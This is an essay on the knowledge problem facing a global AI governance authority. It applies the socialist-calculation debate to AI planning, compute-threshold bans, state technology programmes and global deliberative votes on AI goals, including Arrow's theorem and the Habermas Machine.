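In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machinery. In a market economy these all have prices, so the builders can add up the costs and compare the total with the savings. Mises argued that iron and coal would have no prices if the government owned all of them and never bought or sold them. Without prices, the government can't add tons of iron to hours of labour. It may know that people would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil, and still be unable to work out the most economical way to make the wine.

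Mises allowed two exceptions. The head of a household can see all of its production at once and doesn't need prices. An economy that never changed could, in theory, keep repeating a pattern it inherited from a market.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a government could find the right prices by trial and error. In his scheme, as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes it, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. Suppose the board prices steel at 80 a ton, and factories order 120 tons while the mills offer only 80. The board raises the price until, at 100 a ton, orders and supply are both 100 tons. It sets prices by watching for shortages and surpluses, which appear even without private ownership.

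In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange called even this method old-fashioned. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. But he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check a computer's forecasts of demand against actual sales. He also saw that today's prices are a poor guide to large investments, because such investments change what people want. For example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. Lange concluded that governments should plan long-term investment instead of leaving it to the market. But one could as easily argue for leaving it to the market, because if nobody knows whether people will want televisions, it helps to have several investors who can guess differently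 and lose their own money.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central planner's main difficulty is getting the data, not solving the equations, because the data don't exist in any one place. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Officials can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in quality and location, and a decision may depend on those differences. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later stressed that some knowledge also can't be put into words. An experienced baker, for example, may know when dough is ready without being able to say how.

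Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know why. Lange's board could also raise the price of tin, but it would first have to notice the shortage, and it would set prices for broad categories of goods, even though the details within each category change every day.

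### An AI as planner

Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. Suppose a megawatt-hour of electricity takes 0.2 tons of steel to produce, a ton of steel takes 0.5 megawatt-hours, and households want 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and no steel. The planner needs outputs of electricity (E) and steel (S) that satisfy E = 100 + 0.5S and S = 0.2E. The answer is about 111 megawatt-hours and 22 tons. Computers can solve such equations for a very large number of goods, and according to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue. That paper proposes using machine learning to forecast demand, insofar as consumption changes slowly. Finding figures like the 0.2 and the 0.5 is harder, because they differ between factories and change whenever an engineer improves something.

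In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can increasingly supply this kind of knowledge too. It can read old records, infer from experts' behaviour what they know but can't explain, and find patterns no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know more about local customers than any distant executive, but Walmart can now reverse that advantage by applying machine learning to its sales data.

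The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Central ownership helps if the cafés gain a lot from joint direction, but it hurts if managers who own nothing put in less effort. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of that value, before any gain from joint direction, that the manager could produce alone. Central ownership is better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is sure to be better when joint direction raises the value by more than 60 per cent.

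The result depends on headquarters being able to obtain what the managers know. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model, however large the potential gains from coordination, because headquarters can't realise them without that knowledge. This is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will remove the obstacle by turning local knowledge into something a company can copy and move.

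Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could also move the other way. Managers at a café chain's headquarters know a lot about marketing and supplies that they have never written down. If AI gave that knowledge to everyone, a café owner might not need the chain. He also objects to the jump from a model of firms to sweeping conclusions about socialism and command economies. This objection is important for a world authority because a café chain can look at its rivals' prices and will go bankrupt if it plans badly enough, and neither is true of a government with no rivals.

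An AI planner would also need people to keep producing new knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people add to society's general knowledge when they learn for themselves. In the model, AI gives them less reason to learn, and in the worst case useful general knowledge gradually disappears. A planner might therefore do well for a while by using what people had learned under the old system, and then do worse.

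Direct tests of AI planning are still very artificial. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulated economies with 150 sectors and compared a planner with two kinds of market. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for one with more trading and hedging. But only the planner could use a table of which sectors supply which others, and in a typical simulated economy about 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. Nobody in the simulation could invent a new product, which leaves out much of what Hayek and Lange disagreed about. Fernández Salguero says the experiment doesn't show that planning is superior.

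### What different AI rules require an authority to know

How far Hayek's objection applies to a global AI authority depends on what the authority tries to do, since it would not have to plan the supply of goods such as tin.

| Task | What the authority must know | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid one kind of system | How to recognise the system, and who could build it | Scientists, chip makers and inspectors, in part |
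| Cap the pace | How capability relates to something measurable, and how fast safety research is advancing | Developers, in part |
| License models | How a model behaves in the uses people find for it | Developers, testers and millions of users |
| Choose research directions | Which untested ideas will work | Nobody yet |

The objection is strongest when the authority has to choose research directions. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Most AI researchers had given up on such networks years earlier, though a Canadian research institute kept funding a small group that worked on them. A world research board in 2005 would probably have backed something else. Better data would not have helped it much, because nobody had yet run the experiments that proved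 the majority wrong. An AI planner would have the same problem unless it could run the experiments itself, and even then it would have to choose which ones to run.

Hayek's writing supports the objection less when the task is to forbid one kind of system. In the 1945 essay he grants that well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he says that banning certain poisons is fully compatible with competition, as long as the benefits exceed the costs. A government can ban a poison without knowing what people should make instead.

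In *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, the philosopher Gaus (2019) thinks nobody can guide a whole modern society towards a chosen goal, because its laws and customs interact so closely that two nearly identical sets of rules can have very different results. But he thinks a government that cares about only one thing has a reasonable chance of changing it, provided it knows many of the causes and there aren't too many layers of feedback. If the government also cares about three other things, fixing one disturbs the rest. A body whose only job was preventing superintelligence might therefore succeed, while one that also had to look after growth, jobs and fair access to AI would probably fail at several of these tasks.

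Even a single ban raises Mises's problem, because nobody can try to sell a forbidden system and so learn what it would have been worth. This matters less when the danger is extreme. Someone who thinks a system has a one in ten chance of killing everyone can support a ban without knowing whether the system would raise output by 5 per cent or 50, but someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would need to know.

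Recognising a superintelligent system is harder. Chemists can identify a poison by its structure, but nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, and developers are sometimes surprised by what their own models can do. The authority would have to forbid something it can measure instead, such as training that uses more than a set amount of computation.

A cap on the pace of development requires more knowledge. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, the right pace depends on how quickly safety research advances, which nobody measures well. But the authority can let firms decide who uses the permitted computing. If they trade permits, the authority can learn from the price roughly what a little more computing is worth to them, though not how much harm the extra risk does to everyone else. Lange's method of trial and error could then help the authority adjust the cap. The method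 works well for steel because a wrong price causes a shortage that the board can see and correct, but the authority may not get a second try if too loose a cap leads to a disaster.

How much a licensing authority needs to know depends on what it licenses. Checking a model for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, mostly takes technical expertise. But officials who have to approve each use need to understand hospitals, law firms and farms almost as well as the people who work in them. The authority could avoid needing much of this knowledge by leaving ordinary uses to those institutions and their existing regulators.

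### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose an authority bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because it thinks models that need more would be too dangerous. If better algorithms make training r times as efficient each year, then after two years a capability that used to take 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶ divided by r².

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
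|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 130 |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. Inspectors would easily find 32,000 chips, but 130 would fit in an ordinary server room.

The 3-fold rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so the 6-fold rate is a little above that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025), which compared models across many tests, found somewhat higher rates. Aaron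 Scher of MIRI argued in a 2025 blog post that the rate might be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with a capability that already exists. So 16-fold is high, but some informed people think the real figure is higher.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, however, found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the past gains came from methods that help more at larger scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, a group with 130 chips may be less of a threat than the table implies. An authority would have to choose its limit while experts disagreed about this by a factor of ten or more.

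The authority would also have to decide whether the limit is meant to cover only the most advanced models or to stop a particular capability, because a limit left at 10²⁶ would keep doing neither. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the computation used for the largest models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the limit would have to rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years to keep covering only the most advanced models. To keep stopping the same capability, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period, at the 3-fold rate.

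Developers know more than anyone else about their own efficiency, but they would have a reason to hide it. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity because planners who found it would raise the factory's target the next year. Similarly, if a developer reported a method that needed a tenth of the usual computation, the authority might cut the developer's computing limit tenfold. The authority could send inspectors to look for such methods and could pay for them, but it couldn't rely on developers to volunteer them.

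Current laws use these thresholds to trigger safety and reporting duties, so a wrong threshold does less harm than it would with a ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also add models below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, uses 10²⁶. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. At the rates in the table, a one-year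 delay could leave the threshold wrong by a factor of 3 to 16.

A more serious difficulty for a ban is that training a given model takes fewer chips as methods improve. After five years at the 6-fold rate, four chips running for 90 days could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't require monitoring anyone with so few chips. The authority would then have to monitor ordinary computers or rely on research limits like those that Scher and colleagues propose. But to enforce such limits, officials would have to judge which research could lead to dangerous efficiency gains, and they can't know that for untested ideas. Hayek's objection is therefore weak against a ban on very large training runs, but it becomes stronger the longer the ban lasts. At the 3-fold rate, the authority would have to look for groups of about 130 chips after five years, which is difficult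 but much less intrusive.

### What state technology programmes achieved

The Soviet Union tried to plan nearly everything. American estimates that Gur Ofer collected in *Soviet Economic Growth: 1928–1985* (1987) show output growing by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but only about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. They could explain the slowdown without any fall in productivity growth. Soviet planners kept adding the kinds of machinery they already understood, but each addition raised output by less because machines were a poor substitute for workers.

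In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. This made some sense, because Soviet factories were making many incompatible machines and copying IBM gave users access to a great deal of existing software. But Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the country's best computer, opposed the decision. The Soviet Union got a standard family of computers but accepted that it would be behind, and the first copies appeared only after IBM had announced its next generation in 1970.

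Mises observed that state enterprises adopt improvements because they can see them working in private firms at home or abroad. The Soviet government could copy IBM's computer design after IBM's customers had shown that it succeeded. A world planner would have no one to copy. IBM was also a large planned organisation, and it risked about $5 billion on the System/360, but it had rivals, and its customers could have refused to buy the computers.

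Japan's trade ministry tried to get ahead of the market in 1982 by launching the Fifth Generation project, on the theory that future computers would reason by logic and use many processors at once. The project lasted about ten years, cost more than $400 million and produced working machines, but they had almost no commercial use. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised ones weren't worth buying. Private investors made a similar mistake with Symbolics, an American company that sold specialised AI computers in the 1980s and went bankrupt in 1993. Neither failure did much damage, because other companies were free to make ordinary computers. If only one international project were allowed to build advanced AI, a mistake like this could hold back the whole field.

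The Apollo programme is the usual counterexample. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and NASA landed people on the Moon in 1969. Everyone could tell what success would look like, and the physics was largely known. NASA's leaders still needed knowledge from people below them. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of its research centres, had to go around his superiors to argue for sending a small lander down from lunar orbit, the method NASA eventually used. Mises could also fairly have said that NASA had no way to calculate whether the trip was worth the money it cost, about $25 billion. A crash programme on AI safety would have a harder time than Apollo, because nobody knows how to tell when a highly capable AI system is safe.

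Taiwan's government chose to build a chip industry and succeeded. A state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and in 1987 the government put up nearly half the money for TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC is now the world's leading producer of advanced chips. But the government started with technology that already worked elsewhere, and TSMC had to win orders from foreign customers who had no obligation to buy from it.

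China combines national plans with local competition. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and left much of the work to competing cities, provinces and companies. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) found that facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning government contracts that gave them access to more surveillance data. The contracts helped the industry, though they may have harmed the people under surveillance. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, grew out of a hedge fund and was not among the firms the central government had picked as national champions. Local competition also wastes money. A chip company in Wuhan with local government support announced investments of more than 100 billion yuan and closed in 2021 without reaching commercial production.

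Governments chose which projects to attempt, and writers remember the spectacular ones, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often state programmes work. But the successful ones had a clear target or customers who could reject the product, and usually both. A global authority could have a clear target if it only tried to prevent something. If it also developed the technology, outside customers would be much harder to find, because everyone would depend on the same project.

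### Whether to wait until more is known

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments know too little to take big steps yet. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours in September 2025, meaning that early rules shape what people build and become hard to reverse. His example is open-source models, which anyone can download and change. They might turn out to be the best protection against a few companies gaining too much power, or they might be terrible. A government that restricted them now could cause the concentration of power it wanted to prevent.

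Ball makes a similar point about how AI systems will learn new skills after release. Developers might only give them a much longer record of past work to consult, and existing rules could then still fit. Or the systems might change themselves continually as they work, which would make a safety test before release much less useful for predicting what they do a year later. He doesn't want a law that assumes either outcome.

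Ball's views changed as he learned more. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, in 2024, and supported the more modest SB 53 in 2025. One reason was that OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, shortly after the final amendments to SB 1047. It convinced him that capabilities would advance quickly. Waiting is supposed to allow this kind of learning, but Ball could change his mind in a few weeks, while a legislature can take a year or more to pass a law, and an international agreement usually takes longer.

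Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objected that a government that waits for a danger to become clear may have no time left to build the institutions it needs. He suggested that it could adopt rules a little early, see how they work and improve them. Ball replied that a democratic government is supposed to react to what people want, and that nobody yet knows what form the technology will take. Wiblin granted that governments are bad at changing rules once they have made them, which makes early mistakes more harmful.

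Waiting to regulate also has effects that are hard to reverse. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, no later law can recall the copies. Companies that reorganise around a product will lobby to keep it, just as they would lobby to keep a favourable rule. Governments therefore need to ask which mistakes they could undo. They could repeal a reporting requirement fairly easily. They could also lift a ban on open-source models, but the people who worked on them might have moved to other jobs by then.

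Ball accepts some early measures, which Wiblin's summary of the interview lists as transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and work on well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption. These need little foresight, and the first two would also give governments some of the knowledge they lack. Ball expects compute thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate companies according to what they spend on research and development, which they already track for tax purposes. A spending limit would not need updating for every gain in efficiency, but a small team with a very efficient method could stay below it as easily as below a compute threshold.

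Ball said that even if he were emperor of the world, he would not impose the measures he thinks might be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions. That is a good attitude for anyone with so much power. But he also thinks an AI system is unlikely to turn against humanity, and if he distrusted that intuition too, he would have less reason to hold back.

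## Voting on what counts as flourishing

A global AI authority would need someone to set its goals, however much it knew. Data can't settle how much freedom to give up for an extra percentage point of growth, so many supporters of global governance want to ask the public. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make deliberation by citizens from around the world central to international AI governance. Deliberation here means structured discussion among informed participants before a collective decision. Chowdhury argues in *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* that governing through growth and trade can no longer deal with planetary crises, and that governments should rely more on shared decisions and less on markets alone.

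Suppose a global AI authority asks the world's people whether it should put security, freedom or growth first as AI develops. Somebody has to decide who takes part, write the question, inform the voters, combine their votes and turn the answer into rules, then find out later whether that answer was a mistake.

### Who takes part

The political scientist James Fishkin has long argued that it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully about the issue all at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this Fishkin's trilemma. In a mass vote everybody counts equally, but most voters have little reason to study the question. In an open online forum many people can discuss it, but organised groups may dominate. A small random panel can discuss it carefully and on equal terms, but nearly everyone else has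 no say.

The closest thing to a world panel so far is the Global Assembly of 2021. Its organisers picked 100 points on a population map by lottery, local organisations found candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose the members. The members came from 49 countries and discussed the climate and ecological crisis for 68 hours, mostly through interpreters and over video. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They probably resembled humanity better than any parliament does, but each member represented about 79 million people, and about three quarters of the world's countries had no member.

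California tried the opposite approach in May 2026, when it opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident and asked for their views on AI. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. But participants volunteered, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

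A vote that included everyone would bring together publics that disagree about what kind of government is good. The 64 per cent support for autocratic rule that Forethought cites is an average over very different countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 24 countries in 2023, about 85 per cent of Indians said that rule by the military, or by a strong leader whom parliament and the courts can't restrain, would be a good way to govern. About 32 per cent of Americans and 8 per cent of Swedes agreed. With one vote per person, India would have well over 100 times as many votes as Sweden.

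These answers don't predict how anyone would vote, because most people in the same survey also approved of representative democracy. But they make it easier to see why the blogger Zvi (2025), in *AI #132 Part 2*, thinks people would dislike the results of a global democratic vote, even if it were free and fair everywhere. A vote for an autocrat would also be unusually hard to reverse, since the autocrat could cancel the next vote. An authority could keep such options off the ballot, but then whoever chose the exclusions would have made the most important decision before the vote began.

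### Who writes the question

The choice between security, freedom and growth leaves out equality, religious duty and the survival of small cultures. It also assumes that AI development will continue, so a voter who wants it to stop has to pick security and hope officials understand that.

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains that governments usually convene citizens' panels to answer a specific question, such as whether to keep building nuclear power stations. "What is flourishing?" is much vaguer, so the people who turn it into a specific question have a lot of influence over the answer.

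AI companies have tried this on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers then removed some statements, merged others and trained a model on the result, which overlapped by about half with the principles Anthropic had written itself. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world which chatbot answers they preferred. It reported that they mostly agreed with its existing rules, and it decided which disagreements should change them. Both exercises gave the public some influence over how a chatbot behaves, but neither company asked participants whether it should build more powerful models.

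*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more for the future than imagining the best final state, because institutions can steer societies away from disaster or towards it. On that view, a global ballot could ask how the authority should make decisions and who may overrule it, rather than what flourishing is. People who disagree about flourishing might still agree that they want to be able to change their minds.

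### What happens when people deliberate

Fishkin has been running deliberative polls since 1994. He surveys a random sample, gives them balanced briefing papers, brings them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then surveys them again. In September 2019 he and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. Support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats. The researchers also surveyed a comparison group that stayed at home, so they could separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news.

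Ireland has linked deliberation to binding votes. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly selected members and a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64 per cent of those voting wanted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In the referendum of May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's conclusion had surprised many politicians, but it was close to what the public wanted.

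Such panels are slow and expensive. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do some of the work. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
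2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes a new set that takes the criticisms into account.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member wrote statements to compete with the machine's and earned a bonus whenever the others preferred them. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest advantage over trained amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional mediator.

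Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. With a mediator, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In groups of five, that is equivalent to about one person in every five groups switching from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, agreement did not rise.

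The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In divided groups, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Another 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, used the system in three weekly sessions. On five of the nine issues, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier, for example, rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. These sessions had no expert witnesses, and the system can't check facts. If all five members of a group start with the same false belief, the system may help them express it in words they all like.

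*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the researcher Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation. People can reason well together and still disagree, and a decision about flourishing might be better if the record showed where they disagreed.

Scale is also a problem. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion goes on, so their attention limits how many can take part. Tessler and colleagues estimate that a newer model could take in a thousand opinions at once. The world's adults, about 5.7 billion people, would make up 5.7 million groups of that size, and somebody would then have to combine all the groups' statements.

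All these studies measured whether people changed their minds, agreed more or liked the result, but not whether the policies they chose worked. A case from Texas offers some evidence on that. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies held deliberative polls of their customers, and the proportion willing to pay a little more for renewable power rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The state began requiring renewable capacity in 1999 and now produces more wind power than any other state. Texas also has a lot of wind, and federal tax credits paid part of the cost, so it is hard to say how much the deliberation contributed.

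### Three groups and no winner

Suppose the world's voters have deliberated and now form three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Security | Freedom | Growth |
| B | Freedom | Growth | Security |
| C | Growth | Security | Freedom |

Whichever goal the authority chooses, two thirds of the world would prefer another. Groups A and C prefer security to freedom, groups A and B prefer freedom to growth, and groups B and C prefer growth to security.

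If the authority holds two votes in succession, whoever sets the order of the options can decide the result. If security and freedom go first, security wins but then loses to growth. If freedom and growth go first, security wins the second vote, and if growth and security go first, freedom does. The voters' preferences are the same each time, but the option left for the second vote always wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can rule out all such trouble. Suppose there are at least three options, and voters may rank them in any order. We might want a voting method that meets these conditions:

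- It always gives a consistent collective ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all of them. In practice, most voting methods violate the condition about pairs. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of voters. If each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, then for every 100 voters freedom gets 110 points, security 105 and growth 85, so freedom wins. But if growth, which came last, had not been on the ballot, security would have beaten freedom by 65 to 35.

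Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the Schulze method as an example of how the Habermas Machine can count its simulated votes. This method would choose security here, because it in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, the 60 to 40 vote for growth over security. Both voting methods are reasonable, so whoever chooses between them is also choosing between freedom and security.

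Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that democracy is meaningless or that cycles are common. If every member of a large electorate ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear only about 9 per cent of the time. Real opinions also have more structure than random rankings. If everybody sees the options as points on a line, say from strict limits on AI to none, and prefers options closer to their own position, a cycle can't occur and the middle voter's choice wins. Christian List, Fishkin and two colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation brought people closer to this pattern, especially on issues they hadn't thought about much. This is an advantage of deliberating before voting, but it probably helps less with flourishing, because security, freedom and growth don't lie on a line.

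The theorem also applies only to rankings. People could instead score each option from 0 to 10, which would show how strongly they feel, but then a voter could exaggerate to get more influence.

A unanimous vote for growth would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions and could still be a terrible mistake, because those conditions don't address whether the winning option is good.

### Who carries out the result

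If voters chose security, officials might restrict open-source models, monitor private computers or forbid some kinds of research, and they could call any of these the people's choice. A vaguer ballot question would give officials more freedom to interpret the result.

Governments often change even specific recommendations before acting on them. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 brought together 150 randomly selected people. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but his government later weakened or dropped many of them, and the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2021 that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government put a weaker wording to a referendum in 2024, and 74 per cent of voters rejected it.

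The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, after three sessions on subjects that included AI. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, so it can still ignore any of them. Some freedom to do so is sensible, since 150 people can't draft laws in three sessions. But Irish voters could reject their government's wording when they disliked it. People would have no such chance if a global authority asked for the world's opinion once and then interpreted the answer itself.

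### How anyone learns that the choice was wrong

Hanson's account of selection raises an objection that applies even if all the earlier steps go well. Voters choose what sounds admirable to them now, but the results arrive later, sometimes after the voters have died, and fall mostly on other people. Voters don't lose influence for choosing badly, and when the decision is global, no other society has chosen differently. So no part of the process reliably removes a bad choice. In the valley where villages stored grain, by contrast, a bad harvest removed the bad habit whether or not anybody understood it.

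One reply is that voters do change their minds. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after people had seen the smuggling and the gangs. Voters can also remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know what it should have done instead.

However, voters notice some things much more easily than others. In a 2009 study of American spending on natural disasters, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. This is worrying for AI because most of the benefit of a good safety rule would come from preventing accidents.

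Reversals can also be hard to interpret. In 1983, 67 per cent of Irish voters voted to put the ban on abortion into the constitution, and in 2018, 66 per cent voted to remove it. Nobody under 52 at the second vote had been old enough to vote in the first. Supporters of the change say Ireland learned from the suffering the ban caused. Hanson could say its values had drifted. The votes alone can't show which view is right, because the two sides disagree about what would count as a good result.

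People learn more from a decision if they agree beforehand on what to measure. The Irish law that followed the referendum required a review, and the reviewer recommended changes in 2023. Tessler and colleagues describe a similar success in the United States, where patients, doctors and the wider public helped to rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors can measure how long patients survive under each set of rules. But the process took 20 years, and a rule about AI could go out of date several times in that period.

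Selection is also slow. If a norm takes a century to do damage, selection won't remove it for at least a century, and many people will suffer in the meantime. Voters who kept good records could correct it sooner. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a single vote on a permanent goal, and much weaker against laws that people review every few years and can compare with laws elsewhere.

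### Hanson on the limits of reasoning about norms

Hanson also doubts that careful discussion helps much with norms. In *Our Rationality Future*, he says people inherited most of their behaviour from cultural evolution, which left no record of why each custom survived. When people began to question their customs, they mostly made up plausible reasons for them. Those who changed their behaviour because of such reasoning usually did badly, and the damage stayed small because most others ignored them.

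Joseph Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Indigenous people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook might skip the remaining steps, and the family could slowly poison themselves over years without connecting the illness to the food. *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post that draws on Henrich's book, suggests that reason usually helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, but might do the opposite in some cases.

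Cassava also shows how better information helps people reason. Chemists can now measure the cyanide in a meal and test which steps remove it. Selection did not solve the problem everywhere. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa about 400 years ago without the Amazonian methods, and some communities there still suffer from cyanide poisoning. Most social norms have no equivalent of a cyanide test, which is a good reason to be cautious about changing them, but also a reason to look for things to measure.

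In Hanson's account, the modern trouble began around 1900, when elites set out to remake culture through abstract reason. Schools kept young people together, and the young formed movements that repeatedly defeated their elders. He thinks these activists could have kept their societies adaptive if they had used reason for that purpose. Instead, they relied on strong moral intuitions and took little interest in where those intuitions came from.

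This is a serious problem for a vote on flourishing, because voters would have to rely mostly on moral intuition. The deliberation in Fishkin's polls might make people better informed about immigration or taxes, but they would have no obvious way to learn from it whether what they admire will serve people in 200 years. But some intuitions that Hanson might call drift also ended real cruelty. The campaign against slavery drew heavily on moral feeling, and few people would wish it had waited for selection to decide the matter.

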